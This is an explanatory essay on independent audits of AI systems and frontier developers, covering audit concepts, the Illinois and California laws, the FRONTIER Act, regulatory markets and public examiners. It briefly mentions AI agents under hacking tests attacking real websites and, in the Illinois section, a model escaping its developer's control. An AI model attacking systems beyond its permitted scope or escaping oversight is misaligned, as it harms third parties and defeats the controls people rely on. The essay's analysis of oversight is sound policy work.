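# Independent AI audits: their rules, the oversight of auditors and the risk of symbolic transparency

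## What an independent AI audit is

An independent AI audit is an examination of an AI system, or of the company that makes or uses it, by an outsider who compares the findings with stated criteria and reports a conclusion. The name and much of the method come from accounting. AI auditing is a young research field, which *Auditing large language models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) traces to a single article from 2014. Laws began requiring audits within a decade. New York City has required bias audits of hiring software since July 2023, and the European Union's Digital Services Act requires large online platforms to have an outside audit every year.

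People use the word "audit" loosely. Some researchers apply it to a journalist's probing of a website, and others to a company's review of its own product. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of audits that look at whole AI systems, found that over half of the documents gave the auditor no explicit role and that most of the audits had no external, independent auditor. Readers therefore learn little from a company's statement that its model passed an audit unless they know who did the audit and what criteria they used. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) uses the word "assurance" instead because "audit" sounds punitive.

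### The parts of an audit

INTOSAI's *Fundamental Principles of Public-Sector Auditing* (2019), the common rulebook of national audit offices, states that every audit has at least three parties: an auditor, a responsible party (the auditee) and the users who will rely on the report. ICAEW's *The five elements*, a guide from an English accountancy institute, counts an engagement as assurance only if it has an intended reader other than the people responsible for the information, though that reader may be the company's own board. Assurance is the degree of confidence that the conclusion gives such readers.

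The auditor also needs criteria, which are the benchmarks for judging the subject, and enough reliable evidence to persuade a knowledgeable person. Here are the parts of an audit in two cases, a hiring tool in New York and a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose AI models).

| Part | Hiring tool | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor | A firm with no part in making, selling or using the tool | An outside team with access to non-public information |
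| Auditee | The employer or the software vendor | The developer |
| Readers | Applicants, employers, the city | Regulators, business customers, insurers, the public |
| Criteria | The city's bias audit law | The developer's safety framework and any law that applies |
| Evidence | Selection rates by sex and race, the data behind them | Test results, training and security records, staff interviews |
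| Conclusion | Whether the tool meets each criterion | Whether the developer's claims hold and its practices meet the standard |

In the hiring case, New York's Local Law 144 requires disclosure of an "impact ratio", which is the rate at which the tool selects one group divided by the rate for the group it selects most often. If a tool passes 50 of every 100 men and 40 of every 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.8. Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024) note in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* that to calculate this ratio, someone must decide whether "selected" means invited to interview or hired. They expect the auditor to judge whether the auditee's choice was reasonable.

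Audits of frontier AI have no such formula. Suppose a developer promises in its safety framework, the published document on how it assesses and limits severe risks, that it will not sell any model capable of serious cyberattacks without certain safeguards. An auditor would have to examine the tests of hacking ability, check that the safeguards work in the product customers use, and find out whether staff with doubts had any power to delay the release.

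In both cases the auditor can either run tests or check the ones the auditee ran. Lam and colleagues favour checking, partly because auditors who grade their own tests are no longer independent of them. They concede that direct testing may protect better against rubber-stamping. Their preference deserves some caution because all of them list an affiliation with BABL AI, a firm that sells audits, and checking is cheaper at scale.

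### Evaluations, red-teaming, certificates and inspections

An evaluation tests what an AI model can do or how it behaves. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) explains that researchers typically give a system a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses. An audit may use the results, but only as one type of evidence, which the auditor weighs against a claim, a scope and a set of criteria, according to *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026). For example, an evaluation might find that a model completes 60% of a set of hacking tasks. The auditor still has to check whether the company tested the same version it released, and whether 60% exceeds the limit the company set for itself.

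Red-teaming is a search for failures by people who act as attackers. According to *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025), it aims to cover the whole range of harms a system could cause. A red team usually produces a list of problems, but without criteria that list does not amount to a pass or a fail.

Certification is a formal statement that a product or organisation has met a standard, and it may follow an audit. Accreditation is an authority's formal recognition that a person or firm is competent and independent enough to do a given kind of audit. For example, an accredited inspection body can certify a car. The TÜV inspection bodies, which now check products from cars to medical devices, grew out of an association that inspected and insured steam boilers. More than 20 entrepreneurs founded it after a boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865, as *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments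 of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) recounts.

Lam and colleagues treat government inspections, such as those of food and drug plants, as a kind of external audit. But an inspector can usually compel access and start a process that ends in punishment, which is a good reason to keep inspections separate from audits. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) describes both arrangements for online platforms. The EU relies on yearly audits by independent organisations, while in Britain the regulator Ofcom can conduct its own inspections or order a report from a "skilled person". Working for the state does not by itself make someone an inspector, since the national audit offices in INTOSAI are also state bodies, and a few of them are courts.

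### First, second and third parties

A first-party review is a company's review of itself. Definitions of other kinds of review vary, and the choice of definition determines whether an auditor paid by the company it audits can count as independent.

*Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) counts an organisation as a third party only if it has no contract with the developer. It classes contractors whom the developer hires, including the big accounting firms, as second parties. Under the international (ISO) definition reproduced in the European Union Agency for Railways' *Audit* entry, work that an outsider does on the company's behalf can be an internal, first-party audit. Lam and colleagues are more lenient than the 2024 paper and accept an auditor paid by the auditee, provided there are rigorous safeguards against conflicts of interest.

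A problem with the strict view is that it makes the annual audit of almost every listed company a second-party review, because the company pays for it. The lenient view relies entirely on safeguards. New York's law bars people from auditing a hiring tool if they helped to develop, distribute or use it, or if they have a contractual and financial interest in a company that did. For frontier models, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that auditors disclose their financial ties and observe cooling-off periods before and after jobs in the industry, and calls for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors.

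An auditor's distance from the company can also limit access to evidence. *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023) points out that a company's own reviewers see internal documents and data, while outsiders without a contract may have only public information. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) warned that a rush to audits would repeat the failures of other industries unless someone first settled the auditors' scope, independence, access and standards.

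### What an auditor can examine

Mökander and colleagues divide AI audits into three layers. A model audit examines a model after its initial training and before release. An application audit examines a product built on the model. A governance audit examines who makes decisions at the company, how it manages quality and what it rewards. An audit at any layer can check compliance with a law.

The layers are connected. If the hiring tool runs on a frontier model, an audit of the model might find that it associates certain jobs with men. Whether any woman loses an interview as a result depends on the product. Lam and colleagues give the example of a screen that shows applicants in pages, where recruiters mostly contact the people on the first page. A test of the scores alone could miss the effect of this layout. If the vendor knew about the problem and shipped the tool anyway, only a review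 of its controls would reveal that.

Brundage and colleagues argue for auditing frontier developers as organisations mainly to avoid "abstraction error", which means drawing a conclusion about the whole from a part. A developer can run a dangerous model internally without selling it, or have a well-behaved model stolen, and no test of the public product would reveal either.

Audits also differ in how open-ended they are. In a compliance audit, the auditor compares the subject with a fixed rule, whereas in a risk audit, the auditor examines how a system works and what could go wrong. Mökander and colleagues thought compliance audits alone were inadequate for large language models because in 2023 there were few settled standards to comply with and the same model could be used for many purposes.

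### How a financial audit works

Most proposals for AI audits borrow from the audit of company accounts, in which management prepares the financial statements and the auditor gives an opinion on them. The PCAOB, the US regulator that oversees auditors of listed companies, keeps these duties separate in its general standard, *AS 1000* (2024), which also requires auditors to be independent "both in fact and in appearance".

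The auditor learns how the business works, judges where the figures are most likely to be wrong, and tests a selection of items, such as by comparing an invoice with a delivery record or a bank balance with the bank's own confirmation. Partly because no auditor checks every transaction, most of the evidence is "persuasive rather than conclusive", in the words of IFAC's *International Standard on Auditing 200*.

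The same standard defines audit risk as the risk of giving an inappropriate opinion on statements that are materially wrong. This risk depends on the probability that a serious error gets into the accounts and past the company's own controls, and on the probability that the auditor's tests then miss it. Textbooks often multiply the two probabilities. If the auditor puts the first at 50% and will accept an audit risk of 5%, the tests can miss at most one such error in ten. The auditor cannot change the first probability, so a company with weak controls needs more testing.

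A misstatement is serious, or "material", if one could reasonably expect it to influence the decisions of people who rely on the accounts. At a company reporting a $100 million profit, $30 million of invented sales would be material, but a few thousand dollars of padded travel claims rarely would be.

At the end of the audit, the auditor offers reasonable assurance, which is high but not absolute, that the statements are free of material misstatement. In a cheaper engagement, the auditor does less work and offers limited assurance, reporting only that nothing came to light to suggest a breach. According to INTOSAI, an auditor who does not give a clean opinion can give a qualified one (the statements are sound except for certain items), give an adverse one (the faults are material and pervasive), or disclaim any opinion for lack of evidence. A clean opinion does not guarantee that the company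 will survive or that its managers run it well, though many readers assume it does. Auditors call this difference the expectations gap.

A frontier AI audit probably most resembles an audit of internal controls, in which American auditors give an opinion on whether a company's checks on its own reporting work. Materiality is harder to apply to AI because most AI risks have no accepted threshold. INTOSAI does allow that some matters are material by their nature, whatever their size, and a model that gives one user real help with a biological weapon would surely be among them. Today's AI assessments also give less confidence than investors get from audited accounts. On the four-level scale that Brundage and colleagues propose, reasonable assurance corresponds to the second level, and the best current practice in AI reaches the first.

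### Symbolic compliance and capture

Audits can fail even when everyone follows the procedure. Symbolic compliance means adopting the visible forms a rule requires without changing the conduct the rule was meant to change. For example, an employer might appoint an officer for bias in hiring and write a good charter for the post, but give the officer no say over the software. Lam and colleagues try to prevent this. Their criteria require evidence that the responsible person can influence changes to the product and has actually done the job.

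People disagree about whether legal duties make the problem better or worse. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, the California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan argued that strong requirements can prevent testing for show. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, replied in effect that organisations facing a legal requirement tend to do the minimum.

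Capture means that rules or standards come to serve the firms they are meant to bind. Bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis are a clear example. Scholl's *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* recounts that banks paid agencies to rate their packages of loans, and that a bank unhappy with one agency's view could go to a more compliant competitor. Agencies ended up giving their top grade, AAA, to packages that did not deserve it.

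### Why demand rose in 2026

In January 2026 Miles Brundage, who had led policy research at OpenAI, launched an institute to promote outside audits and told reporters that insurers and large customers might demand them before governments did, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. Later, AI agents being tested for hacking ability attacked real business and government websites, Jefferson Public Radio reported, and the heads of leading AI companies then committed to third-party audits. Six companies repeated such a pledge at the White House on September 29, according to NPR. By then Illinois had passed a law requiring audits of large frontier developers, California enacted standards for "independent verification organizations" in September, and nearly 30 countries backed a joint call for independent evaluations.

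There are now four competing positions on what should follow: the state should license private auditors, the government should send its own examiners, developers should agree to assessments voluntarily, or audits should not be mandated. Supporters of these positions disagree on six questions: who should pay and choose the auditor, whether supervision makes auditors better, which standards auditors apply and who writes them, what auditors can see and what their tests can show, which firms bear the cost and which avoid it, and when published results change what companies do.

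## The case for private auditors licensed by the state

Most American laws and bills on outside checks of AI assign the work to private auditors and let the state decide who may do it and on what terms. Supporters doubt that a government agency could hire enough people who understand the newest models, or that developers will examine themselves honestly. A private auditor who answers to the state might avoid both problems.

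The state could use private auditors in two ways. Under a compulsory audit, the law requires a developer to hire an outside auditor every year to report whether it followed the rules, much as listed companies must have their accounts audited. In a regulatory market, the state decides what result it wants, such as an acceptable level of risk, and licenses private verifiers who compete over how to check that developers achieve it. A developer that fully followed a weak safety framework would pass a compliance audit, which checks whether it kept its promises, but should fail with a market verifier, who judges whether its precautions are good enough.

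### The argument for compulsory audits

Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues made the early case in *Outsider Oversight* (2022). At the time, most checks on AI products came from the companies themselves or from outside journalists and academics. Raji and colleagues thought neither group could hold a company to account for long, because insiders answer to their employer and a company can cut off outsiders whose findings it dislikes. They looked at auditing in finance, environmental protection and health care, where the law often gives outsiders a protected role. For AI, they proposed a national incident reporting system to show auditors where to look, and an oversight board to accredit auditors and arrange their access. They concluded that audits alone would probably not make companies accountable, and that much depends on the institutions around the audits.

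*Frontier AI Auditing*, the January 2026 paper by Brundage and colleagues, is the fullest statement of the case. Its argument starts with information that developers have good reason to keep secret, such as how they guard their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy) and the exact questions they use to test a model's knowledge of pathogens. Even with transparency laws, the public must therefore take some of the most important claims on trust, and full publication would not help readers who lack the expertise to interpret the material. An auditor can read the secret material under a duty of confidentiality and publish only a conclusion. Brundage and colleagues add the commercial argument that when nobody can tell which systems are trustworthy, some customers avoid AI where it would help them, and others use it where it is dangerous.

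A developer could accept all of this and still prefer to hire an auditor voluntarily. The case for making audits mandatory also assumes that the companies with the most to hide are the least likely to volunteer. That seems right, and it is the usual reason for requiring companies to have their accounts audited.

### What Illinois requires

Illinois was the first state to require such audits. Its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026. California and New York already had laws requiring large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents but, as the law firm Cooley points out, neither state requires an independent audit of compliance.

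The audit duty applies to a "large frontier developer". This is a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning, and that together with its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) note in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that California and New York use the same revenue threshold, so a developer with the heavier duties in those states will usually need an auditor in Illinois.

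Auditors check compliance with one section of the Act, which contains four main duties. A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report on each new frontier model with a summary of its risk assessments, send the state regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally, and make no materially false statement about catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic under the Act if a model could contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model doing one of a few listed things, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without human supervision, or escaping its developer's control. The Act does not cover biased hiring software.

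Cooley and Levi et al. both describe the audit as covering the whole Act, but the Act gives it a narrower scope. The duties to report a serious incident within 72 hours and to protect whistleblowers are in sections the audit doesn't cover, so an auditor does not have to check whether the developer reported its incidents to the state on time. The framework must cover ten topics, including danger thresholds, safeguards and security, but the developer chooses its own thresholds and safeguards, so the audit mostly checks whether the company keeps its own promises.

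Under the Illinois Act, the first American law to require audits of frontier developers, an auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience of employing or contracting people with technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. The Act also requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In accounting, that phrase refers to a definite body of rules, but frontier AI has no equivalent yet. Illinois does not license auditors or name anyone to judge their competence in advance, a job that Raji and colleagues wanted to give to an oversight board. The developer therefore makes the first judgement when it picks an auditor.

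The Act's conflict-of-interest rules bar a developer from hiring an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay for the audit, but neither the payment nor its size may depend on the result. This rules out a bonus for a clean report, but the auditor can still hope to be hired again the next year. The Act does not limit how many years an auditor may serve the same developer or require a waiting period before an auditor takes a job there.

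The Act's access rules are more generous. The developer must give auditors all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of whatever it has published. It may require auditors to read the materials on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. The clause covers "materials" but does not mention interviews with staff or direct use of the models. An auditor would probably need both to find out whether a documented safeguard works in practice.

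The auditor must report whether the developer substantially complied and explain any material deviation. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for the framework have any real power. This is a sensible guard against symbolic compliance. The report must disclose the audit team's members, conflicts of interest and methods, and the kinds of information they reviewed. The lead auditor must sign it.

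The developer receives the report and decides what to remove from it. Within 30 days it must publish a summary and a copy, from which it may cut whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe and justify the cuts as far as those concerns allow. It then sends the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. Both offices can ask for access to the report, but the Illinois General Assembly made that access subject to the same redactions.

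DLA Piper's legal guide *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) concludes that no state body has an explicit right to the full version. The Act's drafters seem to have expected the state to obtain full copies somehow, because the Act exempts them from freedom-of-information requests. The Attorney General could presumably demand a copy in a lawsuit, but officials need to suspect something before they sue, and the developer may have removed the passage that would have made them suspicious.

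A developer that skips the audit or breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Only the Attorney General can bring the case. For the smallest company the Act covers, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. The penalty clause does not apply to auditors, even if they are careless.

The audit duty begins on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a developer crosses the thresholds, whichever is later. Illinois developers must have a framework from the same day, so without California's framework requirement, in force since January 2026, the first auditors would have almost no record of compliance to examine. If a federal law sets equivalent or stricter requirements, including independent audits, the state agency can designate it, and developers can then comply with the federal law instead.

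### A duty without settled standards

The most serious objection to the Illinois approach is that it requires audits that nobody yet knows how to perform. Few people are competent to audit a frontier developer, and there is no agreed standard for how much testing is enough. Developers will still produce the reports the law requires. These reports will probably resemble financial audits but give far less assurance, and companies can then show them to customers and courts.

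The legal advice developers are receiving is an early sign of how companies may respond. Cooley tells them that rigorous audits can catch weaknesses before they lead to lawsuits. It also warns that a report could become a roadmap for regulators and evidence in litigation, and advises developers to review the role of legal privilege (the right to keep communications with lawyers secret) in the audit process. This is ordinary, competent advice, but if developers use it to keep their franker discussions from the auditor, the auditor will learn less than the access clause seems to guarantee.

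Supporters of compulsory audits mostly accept the description but reject the conclusion. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance and want the leading developers to move soon from the first to the second. Demand for audits may also have to come before standards. The United States began requiring audited accounts from listed companies in the 1930s, when auditing standards were thin, and the profession wrote many of its rules afterwards. One of the main prompts was the discovery in 1938 that the drug company McKesson & Robbins had invented about $19 million of assets. Its auditors had missed the fraud because they did not routinely count stock or write to customers to confirm debts, and both checks then became standard.

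The history of accounting suggests that an early, crude mandate can improve, but that the improvement may not come until after a disaster. In accounting, the disaster cost investors money. A failed audit of a model that can help someone make a pathogen could be much worse, so the case for learning gradually from mistakes is weaker for AI. Still, even a crude audit could catch a developer that publishes a promise and then ignores it, which outsiders now have little means of discovering.

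### How a regulatory market works

Gillian Hadfield, an economist and legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic, would not wait for a settled rulebook at all. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), they argue that legislatures lack the specialised knowledge to turn public demands into technical requirements, and that self-regulation does not make companies answer to the public. Their alternative works like this:

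1. The government sets the outcomes it wants, such as a maximum rate of accidents, and leaves the methods open.
2. Private organisations devise ways of achieving those outcomes and apply for licences. Each has to persuade the government that its approach works.
3. The law obliges companies in the industry to buy the services of a licensed organisation, but lets them choose which one.
4. The licensed organisations compete for clients on cost and convenience, which gives them a reason to invest in better tests and monitoring tools.
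5. The government watches the results, and suspends or revokes the licence of any organisation whose clients miss the targets.

Suppose a state allows self-driving cars to cause at most one serious injury per ten million miles and lets licensed private verifiers decide how to meet that limit. One verifier requires a particular set of sensors. Another allows any sensors but monitors every car live and grounds a fleet after a cluster of near misses. A carmaker can choose whichever verifier suits it better. If the cars under live monitoring cause three serious injuries per ten million miles, their verifier loses its licence and its clients have to find another.

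The verifiers in this scheme write the detailed rules and enforce them on their clients, which is more than auditors usually do, so Hadfield and Clark call them private regulators. A partial precedent is the legal profession in England and Wales, where a public board has overseen several regulators of lawyers since the Legal Services Act of 2007. Clark's position at Anthropic is relevant because the company would be one of the customers choosing a regulator.

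Fathom, a nonprofit, is the main promoter of the idea in American politics. Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, argues that AI moves faster than any law, so trying to write perfect rules and freeze them will fail. In its statement on the federal bill closest to its model, Fathom (2026) describes holding both developers and their verifiers to one public standard, the adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk. Verifiers compete and refine their methods, and the government can revoke the licence of one whose work does not hold up in practice. Adequate mitigation is a much vaguer outcome than an accident rate, which makes the government's job considerably harder.

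### How California's bill lost its legal shield

A regulatory market needs customers. Hadfield and Clark would compel participation, while California's SB 813 initially encouraged it by offering protection from lawsuits. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), a record of the bill's successive versions, shows how that protection shrank.

Under the first version of the bill to address AI, the Attorney General would designate private bodies called multistakeholder regulatory organisations for renewable three-year terms. Each would present a plan for keeping risks acceptable, certify models that met its requirements and decertify those that stopped meeting them. If someone sued over an injury or property damage, certification at the time of the injury would be an affirmative defence, so a developer that proved its model was certified could defeat the claim even if the plaintiff had shown that the model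 caused the harm.

The next version replaced the defence with a rebuttable presumption. The court would assume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, and the injured person would have to show otherwise. This protection is weaker, but it still matters a good deal when most of the evidence is inside the company. A later rewrite dropped the presumption too, renamed the private bodies independent verification organisations (IVOs), and put a new state commission in charge of them. Legislators then gave that role to an existing department, the Government Operations Agency. They also changed what auditors would examine. The final text has them assess the internal controls and processes that a company needs to comply with state law, which is much closer to the Illinois idea of an audit than the earlier requirement to check whether an AI system met the state's minimum legal requirements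 for safety and reliability.

The bill became law on September 9, 2026. By January 1, 2028, the agency must publish criteria for designating IVOs and procedures for suspending them, after consulting working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. An IVO may accept payment at market rates from the company it assesses, as long as the fee does not depend on the findings and the company does not control the IVO. Each year, the IVO must report to the agency and the legislature on its methods and changes in its funding.

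The Act does not require developers to hire an IVO or undergo an audit. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, the fact that someone performed an audit to a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action", and a jury may give it some weight or none.

The amendments removed the worst feature of the original bill, its shield against lawsuits. Such a shield gives developers a strong reason to seek the least demanding certifier, and it leaves injured people to bear the losses from that certifier's mistakes. Its defenders can argue that developers will not submit to demanding private rules unless they get something in return. The enacted law will test this argument, because it offers developers very little. Some may hire an IVO to reassure insurers or large customers, but a frank audit could also help their opponents in court.

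California has therefore created an official designation for verifiers without requiring anyone to use them. Its law could complement the one in Illinois, which requires audits but does not specify who is qualified to perform them. California's criteria are due on the day the Illinois audit duty begins, and a California designation would be useful evidence of the "demonstrated competence" that Illinois calls for. Virginia has ordered a study of whether an IVO system would be feasible, according to DLA Piper.

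### The FRONTIER Act

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have had the federal government license IVOs and required large frontier developers to hire them. It would also have overridden state laws on the development of AI models for three years. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that two software industry groups supported the draft, while the co-chairs of a House commission on AI rejected it even as a starting point for talks.

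Obernolte and Trahan then split the draft into separate bills (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). They put the parts on severe risk into the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which they introduced on July 23. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, the institute Miles Brundage launched, praised the bill's "strong auditing provisions" and narrower override of state law.

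The July text has two layers of outside checking. The companies in the upper layer need both kinds.

| | Compliance audit | Licensed verification |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue over three years | More than $50 million | More than $5 billion |
| AI spending over three years | At least $1 billion | At least $10 billion |
| Question | Did the developer follow its published framework? | Do its framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards reduce catastrophic risk enough? |
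| Who may do it | Any competent auditor with no financial interest in the developer | An IVO with a licence from the Commerce Department |
| Frequency | Every year | At least every six months |
| Who receives the report | The developer, which passes on a redacted copy | The Commerce Department and the developer, at the same time |

Much of the bill's wording on compliance audits matches the Illinois law, but its access clause also covers personnel and systems. The bill also deals with secrecy better. A developer that publishes a redacted document must send the unredacted version to the Commerce Department. For IVO reports, officials can obtain the full text and supporting materials on request and challenge redactions they think are too broad.

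To get a licence, an IVO must show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan of its benchmarks and methods. The bill lets the applicant choose its methods, as Fathom wants. Every IVO must judge whether a developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as enough mitigation to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each.

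This definition is weaker than it sounds. Suppose a model has a 1% yearly chance of causing $1 billion of damage, the minimum property damage that counts as catastrophic. The expected loss is $10 million a year, and a popular model would easily bring benefits worth more than that. A verifier who read the standard literally could pass the model with no further safeguards. Another might give extra weight to deaths, or to disasters far above the minimum, and fail it. The bill does not settle which verifier is right, although the Commerce Department could narrow the range when it writes the minimum requirements for assessments.

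After each assessment, the developer has 14 days to tell the IVO how it will respond to the recommended corrections. The IVO then has seven days to give its opinion of the response. Within 30 days of receiving the original report, the developer must send the Commerce Department a summary of the main findings that includes this opinion. If the IVO concludes that new information undermines an earlier finding, it must report that within a week. If it finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary can suspend or restrict the model.

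The penalties reach $1 million per violation for each day it continues, far more than in Illinois. But they apply to breaches of duties such as hiring an IVO, giving it access and filing reports. A developer that answers every report on time but declines to make the recommended corrections does not seem to break any of these duties. The government would have few ways to respond short of an emergency order. Fathom asked for a change on this point, so that officials could push companies to close gaps early.

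The legal benefit in this bill goes to the verifier. A licensed IVO would be immune from lawsuits over catastrophes involving the models it assessed, except for death or serious injury caused by its wilful misconduct, which the plaintiff would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. This is probably because no small verifier could survive a lawsuit over a billion-dollar disaster, and insurers would be reluctant to cover that risk. Victims could not sue a verifier that was merely negligent, so licensing would be the main way to keep verifiers careful.

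Trahan has since revised the bill. The July text would have barred states from adding substantive obligations on audits, but the version she summarized on November 19 would let stronger state laws survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). She had not released the full text ten days later. Hashim, Irwin and Ford's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that the revised bill still relies on IVOs, sets no binding federal safety standards and lets the government block dangerous models. Obernolte has not formally joined it. Anthropic has circulated its own draft, which would require outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department to review the largest developers regularly. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that this draft would override some state laws, including laws on outside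 evaluation.

### Can the state recognise a bad verifier?

A verifier can win clients by doing better work than its rivals or by being easier to please. Before 2008, the bond-rating agencies won clients by being easy to please, even though many of them had official recognition. Hadfield and Clark expect the threat of losing its licence to keep a verifier honest. A lax verifier may attract business for a while, but it loses all of that business when its clients miss the government's targets and its licence is withdrawn.

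Judging verifiers by results works well for self-driving cars, because crashes are common enough to count, but catastrophes are too rare for this method. Suppose the clients of a careless verifier have a 2% chance each year of causing a disaster, and the clients of a careful one have a 0.5% chance. After five years, the careless verifier has about a 90% chance of a clean record, and the careful one about 98%. A government comparing their records would usually see no difference until a disaster happened.

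The July text of the FRONTIER Act addresses part of this problem by allowing the Commerce Department to act before a disaster. The department must revoke an IVO's licence if models the IVO approved turn out to lack acceptable safeguards, unless the IVO had identified the fault and recommended an adequate correction. It must also revoke the licence of an IVO whose methods have become obsolete. It can order extra assessments to reproduce an IVO's findings and ask expert panels for advice.

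These are real powers, but they would have officials judging whether safeguards were adequate instead of counting outcomes. That takes expertise, and the reason for using private verifiers was that government has too little of it. Checking a few verifiers probably takes fewer experts than examining every developer directly. However, the difference may be small, because only a handful of companies have more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending over three years.

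## The case for government examiners

If only a handful of companies are large enough to need a licensed verifier, the state could examine them itself instead. Supporters of this view would usually leave routine checks to private auditors and have public employees run the tests with the highest stakes, such as whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, argues that outside testers are useful to developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

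### What competition does to auditors

In July 2026, Scholl, an independent policy analyst, made an economic argument against relying on private verifiers, in reply to Andrew Freedman of Fathom. Verifiers that do only the government's minimum are faster and cheaper, so they will win clients from those that do more. Scholl expects the whole market to settle at that minimum.

In other industries, customers resist lax standards. Someone buying a building wants a strict fire code because they don't want it to burn down. Scholl doubts that AI buyers will be as careful, since much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on other people. Some buyers may see light oversight as a sign that the developer focuses on features. He also doubts that punishment will keep verifiers honest. The accountants of FTX, the failed cryptocurrency exchange, paid a fine of just $745,000, and governments hesitate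 to destroy a large accounting firm because so few remain.

The state could assign verifiers at random so that developers could no longer shop for a lenient one. But a verifier assigned its clients at random would not attract more of them by inventing better tests, which were the main promise of a regulatory market. This dilemma matters less for a compulsory audit like the one in Illinois, which does not rely on competition to improve methods.

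Scholl was criticizing a version in which developers opt in, but his point about speed and price also applies to the FRONTIER Act, because the largest developers would still choose their verifier. But he does not propose a public inspectorate, and his argument does not show that officials would do better. He mentions that the facts about vaccine safety did not protect vaccines from politics, and this warning applies at least as much to government examiners as to private ones.

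### Which checks suit a public body

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) examines who carries out audits in nine existing regimes, most of them American. It divides each audit into three steps: developing the method, collecting the evidence and judging it. In aviation, public bodies are heavily involved in all three. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the public body only judges the auditors.

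Four criteria make up an audit's "criticality", and the state tended to do more of the work itself when an audit was more critical. Three further criteria affect whether the state can do that work efficiently.

| Criterion | Favours a public examiner when | Advanced AI, as of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about the risk | Nobody has settled how to measure it | High |
| Harm to outsiders | An accident could badly hurt third parties | Disputed, from low to catastrophic |
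| Cost of checking | Tests are long and intrusive | High for simulated attacks, low for automated question sets |
| Sensitivity of information | A leak would be dangerous | High for security reviews and simulated attacks, low for tests that use only a model's answers |
| Number of firms | A few firms dominate, so audits are few | Very few developers |
| Specialised skills | The state has them or can build them | Scarce for model tests, easier to find for governance and security reviews |
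| Public concern | Voters care enough to fund the work | High |

Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take a direct part in testing models for critical risks when testers need sensitive information or access to a model's inner workings. They would have private firms, under public oversight, do most reviews of a company's governance and security and most tests that only involve putting questions to a model. They roughly estimate that a large jurisdiction such as the United States might need hundreds of public staff.

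The division is sensible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the table suggests. Nine cases can show where governments tend to get involved, but Stein and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure whether the audits worked. Some of their measures are also crude, such as counting news results to gauge public concern and using salary to gauge specialised skill. They assign security reviews to private firms because security auditing is a mature trade with established methods, but this fits poorly with their own criteria, which rate the information in those reviews as highly sensitive.

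They also describe a middle option, in which the state appoints a private auditor for each job. The auditor has to please the state to be chosen again, which removes much of the incentive that worries Scholl.

### Examiners inside banks

Bank supervision is the usual model for placing officials inside a company. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, has long stationed examiners full-time at the largest ones. By law they can examine all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. They review loans, read internal reports and talk to managers throughout the year, then rate the bank from 1 to 5 and list the problems it must fix. If it does not fix them, the OCC can fine it, restrict its business or remove its managers.

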